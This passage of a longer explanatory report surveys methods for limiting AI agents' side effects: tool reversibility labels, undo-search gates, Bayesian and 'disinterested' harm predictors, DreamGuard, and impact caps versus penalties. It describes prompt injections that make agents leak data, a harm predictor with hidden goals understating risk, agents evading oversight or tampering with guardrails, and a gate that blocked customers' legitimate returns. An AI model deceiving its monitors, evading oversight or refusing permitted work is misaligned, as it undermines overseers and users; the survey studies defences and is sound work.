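Corrections require somebody to watch the robot all the time. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. It groups similar situations and asks most often where its earlier predictions were wrong. To choose the kind of feedback, it weighs how informative each kind has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to answer. In four simulated domains, this method avoided side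 effects at least as well as the alternatives. In a simulated city, avoiding them raised the average cost of reaching the goal to 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects. The method assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate, and the researchers have yet to test it in a user study.

Even perfect feedback fails if the robot can't represent what the person is reacting to. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the robot's description of the room, the robot couldn't distinguish a push over the rug from a push over bare floor, so the feedback it received seemed contradictory. The method also requires each penalty to apply to a single action, so it misses harms that arise only from a whole sequence. Changing the room is sometimes easier, and the same paper proposes that a person could roll up the rug and leave the robot's plan alone.

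People also overlook effects until they happen. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product was in use in Asia. Feedback after deployment can identify such a problem, but only after it has harmed someone.

### Labels on tools

Language-model agents act through tools, so people can record their judgments more conveniently, by labeling the tools. To call a tool, the model writes its name and arguments, for instance the name of a delete tool and the path of a folder, and the software around the model carries out the request. Many agents use the same tools, so one label on a tool can serve every agent that calls it.

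The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. Programs called servers offer the tools, and the client, the software that runs the agent, calls them. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, indicating whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with anything outside a closed system (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Under the standard, a tool with no hints counts as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside a closed system.

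A client can use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. It might run a read-only tool at once but show a warning before running a destructive one. But many servers supply no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A server can falsely mark its delete tool as read-only, so clients must treat hints as unreliable unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol blog recommends network controls or a sandbox for firm guarantees.

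The destructive hint also does not indicate whether anyone can recover what a call destroys. The delete tool on the server has the same hint whether the agent uses it on the cache or on the second team's folder.

### Restoring and compensating

An agent can recover from an action by restoring the world exactly to its earlier state, or by compensating, which means reaching a different state that people will accept, usually with some loss. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) takes this distinction from 1980s database research on long transactions that a system could not simply roll back. An agent that creates a file can restore the earlier state by deleting it. An agent that books the wrong ticket can compensate by cancelling for a fee, and one that sends a mistaken email can compensate by sending a correction, though the recipient may have read the first email. An agent that deletes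 the only copy of unique data can neither restore it nor compensate for the loss.

Zhai and colleagues prove that when a user changes a request midway, any compensable action that conflicts with the new request imposes a cost that no algorithm can avoid. A conflicting irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the request in full. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it gives designers little information about how often such conflicts occur. In practice, when a better planner can't help, changing the tools can, for example by adding a cancellation function to a booking service or moving the irreversible step to the end of the job.

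### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi, whose registry rates how far people can reverse the effects of tools, use five levels.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step with a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
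| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No step recalls the effect or makes up for it | Never act without explicit authorization |

Exact restoration has three conditions: a full record of the earlier state exists, the party whose authority the agent uses can already write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose the second team's folder had a backup. Deleting the folder would be R3 if only an administrator could restore it, and R1 if the agent's own account could restore everything and no outsider had noticed. A log of deleted file names would not meet the first condition, because it would not record what the files contained.

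The classifier treats any call it does not recognize as R4. When a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class. Rules about a call's arguments can lower the class, but only for narrowly defined safe forms, because a database command that begins with "SELECT" normally just reads but can call a function that writes. An operator can also lower a file edit to R1 by arranging for the file to be copied first, but the edit returns to the higher class if the copy fails. No override can lower the class of a disclosure.

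The registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of these, 333 are in R0, meaning they change nothing, and 115 are in R4, meaning their effects are irreversible, so more than half of the tools that change anything count as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi translated the native MCP hints into the same classes and compared them with the registry's classes for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. The two differed for 118 tools. The hints gave the more cautious class for 85 of these and the less cautious one for 33, including ten tools that are marked read-only in the hints but are R4 in the registry. Part of the gap comes from the translation, because no combination of hints corresponds to R2. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask a person.

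None of this shows that the registry's labels are correct. They are drafts written with AI assistance, and the human review of them was not independent. The reviewer was Sufi, who approved most of the review's ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 were more cautious.

The disagreement was concentrated in the middle of the scale. The review's labels matched the registry's for 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools, but for only 1 of 31 R1 tools. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, which lowered the overall match rate. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the rate to about 74%. Disputes were often about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have noticed the change. It seems harder to establish that a change is fully restorable than to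 recognize a harmless tool or a permanent effect. R1 is also the class of tools that an agent can use to change things without asking first.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see how the labels would work in use. Some runs contained prompt injections, instructions an attacker had hidden in material the agent read. The gate they tested also tracks whether the agent has read any data during the session. Once it has, the gate treats every call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared the gate with a simpler rule that requires asking a person before any write.

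In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The session-aware gate would have requested approval before that action in all 29 runs, and the simpler rule in 18. The 11 extra cases all depend on treating a web page request as a way to leak data, which is possible because an address can carry private text to whoever runs the site. When the researchers counted web requests as ordinary reads, the gate's total fell to 18. Over 1,209 benign runs, the gate made 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the simpler rule. Only 119 of the 770 benign runs that had originally succeeded would have finished under the gate without a request. A replay cannot show whether people would have approved the right actions, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

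### Searching for a way back

The registry gives each call a class. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to look for a specific sequence of steps that would undo the call. The program relies on an ontology, here a set of logical statements about how tools affect one another. A human curator writes these by recording one or more relations for each tool that changes something.

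| Relation | Score of the undo step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | w |
| The effect is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if it holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for this one, at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The tool uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The tool has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the curator's confidence in the relation. The curator also sets the loss, a number representing a cost such as a cancellation fee.

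When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the program rebuilds a record of the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls. It then goes through the proposed calls from last to first, looks up an undo step for each, and checks any conditions against that record. A complete undo sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The gate blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if no complete sequence exists.

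Suppose an agent wants to move a passenger to another flight. The curator is 0.95 confident that the agent could change the booking back, and sets the loss at 0.2 to account for the fare difference. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76, so the gate blocks the call. With a loss of 0.1, the score would be 0.855 and the call would go through. If undoing the change also required a baggage step with a score of 0.99, the sequence would still score 0.76.

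With this arithmetic, an undo step that loses no value but in which the curator has 0.76 confidence scores the same as a certain one that loses 24% of the value, although the first might fail completely. A sequence also gets the score of its weakest step, regardless of its length. Ten steps that each score 0.9 therefore score 0.9 together, but if those scores were independent chances of success, all ten would work only about a third of the time.

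Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six fairly small language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks. The two strongest models lost reward in both the airline and the shop. Qwen3.5-27B's reward fell from 0.660 to 0.541 on airline tasks, and gpt-oss-120B's fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop. In the shop, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which it counted as outside effects, although customers are entitled to ask for them.

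Reward in this benchmark measures how well the agent did its tasks. Nobody labeled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, or checked whether the customer had authorized them, so the gains do not show that the gate prevented harm. A weak agent that makes many wrong bookings could gain reward from almost any rule that stops it from booking. One of the paper's tests suggests this may explain the gains. Kang and colleagues allowed the program to use only exact reversals on the airline tasks, and the airline ontology contains none, so the gate refused nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 gain with the full ontology in that round of tests.

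The program also never runs the undo sequence it finds, so a passing score means only that undoing is possible in theory. But the program gives a reason for each veto, so a person who disagrees can find the relation that caused it and correct that relation.

### What the labels miss

Labels are assigned to tools, but whether a tool's effect is permanent often depends on the situation. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to unsaved text when someone closes a browser tab and reopens it. Chromium and Firefox restored the contents of a plain text box, but Safari did not. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers, so no single label for "close tab" fits every case.

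A tool's risk can also depend on which other tools the agent has. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. It becomes dangerous when the same session also exposes the agent to untrusted content and gives it a way to send data out, because an instruction hidden in that content can make the agent find private messages and pass them on. The client can detect this risk from the tools' separate labels only if it checks them together.

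Undoing an agent's action can also destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second person change the same file, and then restored the agent's saved copy. The restoration erased the second person's work every time. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, the program left the file alone. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A check that only compares the restored state with the original would count both the file restoration and the table deletion as successes.

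Backups cannot undo disclosure, because people who read a public message still know what it said after it is deleted. The registry rates deliberate disclosure R4 for this reason, but it does not count notifications that a tool sends as a by-product. An edit could therefore keep a low class because the file is recoverable, even if the edit automatically emails a summary to outside subscribers.

A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. If the agent changes the settings for the nightly build and restores them in the morning, the team has still lost a night's work. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility should not replace a judgment of severity. Not every irreversible action is bad, either. Sending an email is R4 whether the user has just dictated it or never wanted it sent.

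## Can a separate AI system predict the harm of each action?

A separate AI system could examine each proposed tool call in context and estimate the probability that it will cause harm, and a gate could block the call if the estimate is above a limit. Unlike a label on the delete tool, this predictor could consider which folder the agent is about to delete, who owns it, what its files contain and what the agent did earlier. The predictor could also be wrong, either because it lacks information or because it has goals of its own and understates harm to further them.

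### Using the most worrying plausible theory

Several theories of the world can fit the same data but predict different effects for an action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* considers how a guardrail should handle these differences. A theory here is a rule that assigns probabilities to everything the predictor might observe. Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any data arrive. The predictor multiplies each prior by the probability that the theory assigned to the observed data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives each theory's posterior, its probability given the data. Each theory also assigns a probability that a particular action will cause harm, which is treated as a yes-or-no event.

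Suppose the predictor has three theories about the second team's folder.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that deletion causes harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an old copy | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Most of it exists elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| It is the only copy of current work | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.111, which is the average probability of harm across the theories. If the limit is 0.2, a guardrail that uses the average lets the agent delete the folder. The paper proposes using the theory with the largest product instead. That is the third theory, under which the probability of harm is 0.9, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

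The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that person. Always following the most worried member would never underestimate the danger, but a far-fetched theory could then block an action as easily as a plausible one. Multiplying each theory's harm estimate by its posterior prevents this. If the third theory's posterior were only 0.01, its product would be 0.009, the second theory would have the largest product, and the overall estimate would drop to 0.05.

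The paper proves that, with enough data, the chosen theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. Data tend to raise the true theory's posterior until it is the highest. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm, because its posterior is smaller.

The bound is guaranteed only if the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero, and if there are enough observations, each drawn independently from the same source. The proof shows that the bound holds from some point onward but gives no way to tell when that point has arrived. If the third theory is true but its posterior is still 0.01, the guardrail permits a deletion that has a 90% chance of causing harm.

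An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are not independent. The paper gives a second bound for this case. The predictor ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the kept theories. The third theory has a posterior of 0.1, and the posteriors of all three sum to 1, so the predictor drops it when α is 0.2, and the estimate is 0.05. Lowering α to 0.05 keeps the third theory and raises the estimate to 0.9.

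The second bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. With 1,024 theories and equal priors, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail has to take account of theories that the data have almost ruled out.

### The exploding slot machine

The paper tested these guardrails in a game with a ten-armed slot machine and 1,024 theories. Each arm has a known set of features, and the agent has to learn from its rewards which features pay out. If a single payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms that pay best are also the most likely to cause an explosion, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode also ends after 25 turns or if the guardrail rejects every arm. The results cover 10,000 episodes and several limits on the probability of harm.

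| How the guardrail estimates harm | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability, which no real guardrail would know | Near zero at strict limits, frequent at a limit of 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over theories | Zero at strict limits, frequent at lax ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Theory with the largest product | Few | Low |
| Highest estimate among kept theories, α near 0 | Few | Low |
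| Highest estimate among kept theories, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths reduce it |

Even perfect knowledge did not prevent deaths at a limit of 0.1, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has about a 93% chance of dying. The cautious guardrails prevented deaths mainly by forbidding almost everything. With α in the middle of its range, the second bound did slightly better or slightly worse than the plain average. In this game, the guardrails with a mathematical guarantee had no clear practical advantage over a simple average with a strict limit.

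The paper suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior could reduce the overcaution. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain enough that pursuing reward seems risky. It proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks toward zero over time, and that the agent's own reward-seeking will not trigger any given event that is simple to describe until a mentor has triggered it. The agent is a mathematical ideal, and finding a version that a computer can run remains future work.

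The bounds can also be hard to compute. They are easy to compute for a slot machine with 1,024 theories, but a predictor for real actions would need a neural network to approximate the posterior, and the network's errors could invalidate the guarantee. An agent might also learn to exploit those errors, or tamper with the record of harm that the predictor learns from.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

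A cautious bound helps when the predictor lacks knowledge, but not when it has a reason to understate harm. LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI designed to be safe from the start, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that current models could have such a reason. Developers train them to please users, which in effect teaches them to choose answers based on their consequences and can give them goals nobody intended.

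*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's alternative, a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Most of the text in those data appears as a record that somebody made a claim. For example, a note that reads "this folder is safe to delete" would become the fact that a certain author wrote those words on a certain date. The predictor has to work out separately, from all the evidence, whether the folder is safe to delete.

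Training rewards the predictor only for matching the posterior. It doesn't reward or select predictors for what happens after somebody uses their answers. The predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, compares it to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is.

To use the predictor as a guardrail, a designer first specifies a harmful event. The guardrail then calculates

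log-odds of harm if the system releases an output − log-odds of harm if it abstains

and withholds the output if the difference reaches a threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). An output that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 3% adds 1.12 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail withholds the first output and releases the second, although each adds two percentage points. The scale is therefore strict about making a rare disaster more likely and lenient about adding to a danger that is already large. This may be a poor choice where the danger is already high, because two extra cases of harm in every hundred are just as bad there.

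The guardrail uses abstention as its baseline, much as the stepwise inaction measure uses doing nothing. It compares releasing one output with withholding it and leaves the rule for all other outputs unchanged. Unlike attainable utility preservation (AUP), it counts a reduction in harm as zero, so it never penalizes an output for making things safer. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an output is the cautious choice, but they acknowledge that an agent whose inaction is dangerous would need another safe default.

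### Why such a predictor might not understate harm

The argument for trusting this predictor depends on serious harm requiring many mistakes. An agent trying to escape human oversight would need the guardrail to approve every step, so the predictor would have to rate many dangerous steps as safe, in a consistent pattern over many queries. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few of the predictors that fit the data equally well would make that particular set of mistakes. They also argue that training wouldn't favor those few, because nothing in it rewards the outcome of the mistakes.

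They define a dangerous predictor as one that, even with its guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount compared with never answering at all. Their theorem states that, at every stage of training,

probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, one would group randomly initialized predictors by training error, find the share of each group that is dangerous, and take the largest share. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any group. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

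The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that C exists, so the result is reassuring only if C and R are both small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small but say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. Tests could find enough dangerous predictors to refute a low estimate of R, but they could not show that a low estimate is correct.

To illustrate how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor checking a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe harm to 100 healthy users might require 100 wrong approvals for each user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figures illustrative and do not assume independence in the theorem. In practice, one network's errors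 are rarely independent, which makes R very hard to estimate. A predictor that misjudges a certain manipulative style of reply may misjudge it for all 100 users, so a single flaw could produce thousands of wrong approvals.

The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't depend on C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and its guardrail becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. But someone still has to show that the posterior is good enough, meaning that the data contain enough information to recognize the hazard and that many outputs which each pass the guardrail don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

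The theorem covers only danger that arises from hidden goals in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, attacks through hostile queries, agents that others build on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact. The prior and the data must also be neutral, because someone who chose them with a purpose could bias the posterior. The most likely problem for the second team's folder is probably an honest mistake, which the theorem does not cover.

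Some readers doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the earlier proposal for this system, objects that a strong enough hypothesis generator will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that the equivalent of lasting goals could then arise wherever its model of the world is wrong. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* similarly predicts that the system will have the same alignment failures as an agent.

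*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests some defenses, including giving the predictor no memory between queries and asking it to assume that its answer will have no effect on the world, so that a self-fulfilling prediction would bring no advantage. Bengio and colleagues add that a hidden goal would have to either show up in the predictor's written explanations or produce coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. However, they concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words. LawZero's paper reports no experiments with a trained predictor, so nobody can yet check whether these defenses would work.

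### DreamGuard, a trained predictor

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a working predictor, but it comes with no guarantee about the true probability of harm. It is meant to catch harm that builds up over several ordinary steps. For example, an agent may find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but the last one exposes confidential data.

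DreamGuard first converts the task, the agent's latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers, using a language model that it doesn't retrain. A small neural network keeps a summary of the run so far. The summary has a fixed size, so the computation needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the run. The network predicts the summary after the proposed action and calculates two scores from that prediction.

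One score estimates the probability that the action will immediately cause a hazard, and the other estimates whether the run is heading toward one. To train the second score, Lin and colleagues gave the hazardous step and the step before it a target of 1. The two steps before those had targets of about 0.51 and 0.26, so the network learned to respond to early signs. DreamGuard averages this second score over recent steps and combines it with the first. It blocks the action if the immediate score is high enough and holds it if the combined score is high enough.

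The designer sets the thresholds using safe runs. This involves choosing what share of safe runs may set off a false alarm and recording the highest score in each run. With 99 safe runs and a target of 10%, the threshold is the 90th of those scores in ascending order. This controls how often the guardrail interrupts harmless work but doesn't limit how much harm it misses.

*CORA* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate phone apps, instead lets the operator set a harm budget. It then uses calibration examples to find the risk score above which it should stop an action. The operator knows roughly how much damage to expect, whereas fixing the rate of false alarms gives a rough estimate of how often the agent will stop. Both estimates are reliable only if the agent's future work resembles the examples.

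Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then used the same thresholds on three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs with an intervention | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (runs kept out of training) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The SafetyDrift result is impressive, but the intervention and false-alarm rates on that benchmark are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests a small test with perhaps 27 runs of each kind. On AgentDojo, DreamGuard interrupted almost three in ten safe runs. An intervention also counted as a success even if it came after the first hazardous step, when some damage might already have happened.

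DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds per check. GuardAgent, which has a language model reason about each action, took more than five seconds on every benchmark. A delay that long would badly slow an agent that needs approval for every call.

Lin and colleagues also ran a live test, in which GPT-5.1 acted as the agent on 48 unsafe and 52 benign cases. Without a guardrail, the safety rate was 18.75% and the agent completed 94% of the benign cases. DreamGuard raised the safety rate to 72.92%, though it failed to stop 13 of the unsafe cases, and lowered benign completion to 90%. The next-best guardrail, TS-Guard, had the same benign completion rate and a safety rate of 66.67%, which is three fewer safe cases than DreamGuard.

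When Lin and colleagues removed the immediate-hazard score, DreamGuard caught only 37.5% of the unsafe runs in ASSE-Security, compared with 77.2% for the full system. Without the initial training on how runs unfold, it caught every unsafe run but also raised false alarms on 92% of the safe ones. Predicting what happens next seems to help mainly by letting the system tell harmless actions from dangerous ones.

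The labels behind these figures are uncertain too. Two people reviewed the step at which each unsafe run first became hazardous. For the three benchmarks without their own labels, GPT-5.1 suggested a step before the review. The reviewers agreed on the exact step in 80% to 88% of cases on those benchmarks, and the rest went to adjudication. If people can't always agree on which step caused the harm, the predictions of a model trained on their judgments will also be uncertain.

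### Specified harm and general change

All of these systems predict harm that someone has defined, whereas an impact measure counts change of any kind. *OSGuard* (2026) tests safeguards for agents that operate a computer, and its guardrail can block an action as "unsafe" or as "unrelated" to the user's instruction. The second reason resembles a test for side effects, because it applies to actions the task did not call for, whether or not they do harm. After blocking an action, the guardrail sends the agent its reason, and the agent proposes a different action.

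If the designer of the server's guardrail defines harm as "another team loses data that nobody can restore", the predictor can block deletion of the folder and permit deletion of the cache. But it would not stop the agent from changing the folder's permissions and locking the second team out for a month, because nobody would lose any data. AUP would penalize the lockout, because the second team could no longer finish its project. It would also penalize the agent for installing a tool that helped the second team finish sooner, which the harm predictor would correctly allow.

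A score based on a yes-or-no event also doesn't measure the size of a loss. A 5% chance of losing one file and a 5% chance of losing every file on the server get the same score. The designer could define several events of increasing severity, each with its own limit, but would then have to choose the boundaries between them.

Measuring harm requires a baseline, just as measuring impact does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes a counterfactual account, on which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, from a causal account, on which it harms her if it is a cause of harm. If a scheduled cleanup would have deleted the second team's folder that night anyway, the agent's deletion leaves the team no worse off by morning. It therefore does no lasting harm on the counterfactual account, although it still caused the loss. LawZero's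 guardrail, which compares releasing an output with abstaining, would count little harm from the deletion if the predictor had information about the cleanup.

The two approaches can also be combined. The guardrail in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) checks whether the agent can still avoid every failure in a specified set. It therefore tracks the loss of a particular option, much as relative reachability tracks the loss of options in general. Bengio and colleagues' examples of harmful events include an AI system reducing people's ability to inspect it or shut it down, and one actor gaining more than a set amount of resources. Both are large changes in what people can do, which is what impact measures were designed to detect. A designer could go further and use an impact measure to define the harmful event as any action whose impact exceeds a cap. The predictor would then estimate the probability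 of that event.

Someone still has to choose the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues let designers write it in ordinary language. Their predictor can account for several readings of the definition at once, so its estimate of harm rises if an action is harmful under a plausible reading. They say the definition doesn't have to be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. But they also say a definition that could withstand an AI system's efforts to get around it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

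## Should impact be priced or capped, and how strictly?

Once an outside source has calculated an impact figure, somebody has to decide how much it should count against the task. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact, but a cap limits impact regardless of the reward.

Suppose that clearing the server's cache earns a task reward of 1, and deleting the second team's folder earns 1.5 because it frees more space. Their impacts on the attainable-utility measure are 0.033 and 0.6. Under a penalty of λ per unit of impact, the agent compares 1 − 0.033λ with 1.5 − 0.6λ. Deletion earns an extra 0.5 and adds 0.567 of impact, so the agent deletes the folder if λ is below 0.5/0.567, or about 0.88, and clears the cache if λ is between that and about 30. Above 30, the penalty for clearing the cache exceeds its reward, so the agent does nothing. A cap of 0.1 bars the deletion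 and permits clearing the cache, and the designer doesn't need to know either reward to set it.

The range of workable weights shrinks as the reward for deletion grows. If deletion earns 10, λ has to be above about 15.9. If it earns 20, no weight works, because the agent deletes the folder when λ is below 33.3 and does nothing when it is higher. Deleting the folder one time in 18 and otherwise doing nothing would have the same average impact as always clearing the cache, but a higher average reward (1.11 instead of 1). No weight can therefore make clearing the cache the best choice. With a cap of 0.1, the agent still clears the cache.

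Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove with a simple mathematical example that a fixed penalty can miss the best solution within a limit, and they argue that the problem is common in deep learning. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at roughly 50%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. A method that adjusted the weight during training reached 70% in 15 of 20 settings, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, but each trial requires another training run.

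They also argue that a stated limit makes people more accountable. Raising the cap on the server from 0.1 to 0.7 openly relaxes the requirement. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.8 has the same result, since the agent then deletes the folder, but it looks like routine tuning. An outside source also has reason to prefer a cap because it can set one in its own units without knowing how the agent's rewards are scaled.

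However, a cap of 0.1 gives the agent no reason to prefer an impact of 0.01 to one of 0.09, and it treats 0.099 and 0.101 as very different. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is more suitable for effects people merely want to discourage, where no threshold is obviously right. A designer can also use both. On the server, a cap could protect other teams' data while a small penalty discouraged the agent from needlessly slowing the nightly build.

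### Limiting the average

Reinforcement-learning theory usually expresses a limit as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost to each step and a bound, d, on the total. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses the standard form:

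maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Both totals cover one episode, meaning one complete run of the task. If each job on the server is an episode with a single action, the cost is that action's impact.

A common way to solve the problem is to turn the bound into a price. The training program gives the agent a penalty whose weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, starts at zero and changes as follows:

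next λ = λ + η × (measured cost − d), but never below zero

The price on impact, the multiplier λ, rises while the agent exceeds the bound and falls while it stays below, at a speed set by the step size η. Ramirez and colleagues note that when λ never stops rising, it is often because no policy can meet the bound.

Suppose d is 0.1 on the server, deletion earns 1.5 again, and λ changes after every job. A deletion's impact exceeds the bound by 0.5, and clearing the cache stays 0.067 below it. The agent deletes folders until λ passes 0.88, then clears caches until λ falls below 0.88. One deletion raises λ as much as 7.5 cache-clearings lower it, so the agent deletes a folder in about one job out of every 8.5. The average impact is then exactly 0.1. The method has worked correctly, because the goal is to get as much reward as possible within the bound, and deletion earns more, so the best policy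 uses all the impact the bound allows.

A bound on the average cost can therefore allow rare disasters. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within a bound of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the bound. The paper adds that when a neural network represents the policy, the multiplier method does not guarantee that even the average stays within the bound.

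Language models have the same problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, a method of training on human feedback in which one model scores how helpful each answer is and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness below a limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) found that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of this training, because very safe answers offset unsafe ones. The paper's own method prevents this by counting negative harmfulness scores as zero, and it left only a few unsafe answers per batch. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies a similar rule to the average instead, adding a penalty only when expected harmfulness exceeds the limit. Safe answers can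 still offset unsafe ones within that average, but the paper argues that enforcing the limit on every answer would make training brittle.

Another remedy is to limit the worst outcomes separately. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) uses conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst cases, where these make up a chosen share of all cases. In the example with 100 episodes, the worst tenth has an average cost of 100, so a limit of 25 would rule the policy out. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a related measure to language-model agents, giving rare high-risk outcomes more weight than common low-risk ones.

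These limits reduce disasters but may not eliminate them. If the average impact of the worst tenth of jobs on the server is capped at 0.1, the agent can still delete a folder in about one job out of 85. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that no type of constraint is best everywhere. Limits on the worst cases need good estimates of rare events, limits on the probability of failure need credible probabilities, and worst-case planning needs a justified set of possibilities to plan for. A cap on each action needs none of these, provided the impact figure is right.

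### Ranking safety above the task

A designer can refuse to trade safety against the task by ranking safety first in a lexicographic ordering, which compares options on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), even an infinitesimal gain on the first objective outranks a large gain on the second. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed learning algorithms for such orderings and proved that they converge to the highest-ranked policies. The robot that avoided rugs within an allowed slack also had two ranked objectives, but its task came first.

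Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies this idea to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The agent's utility has five terms, in this order:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. telling the truth
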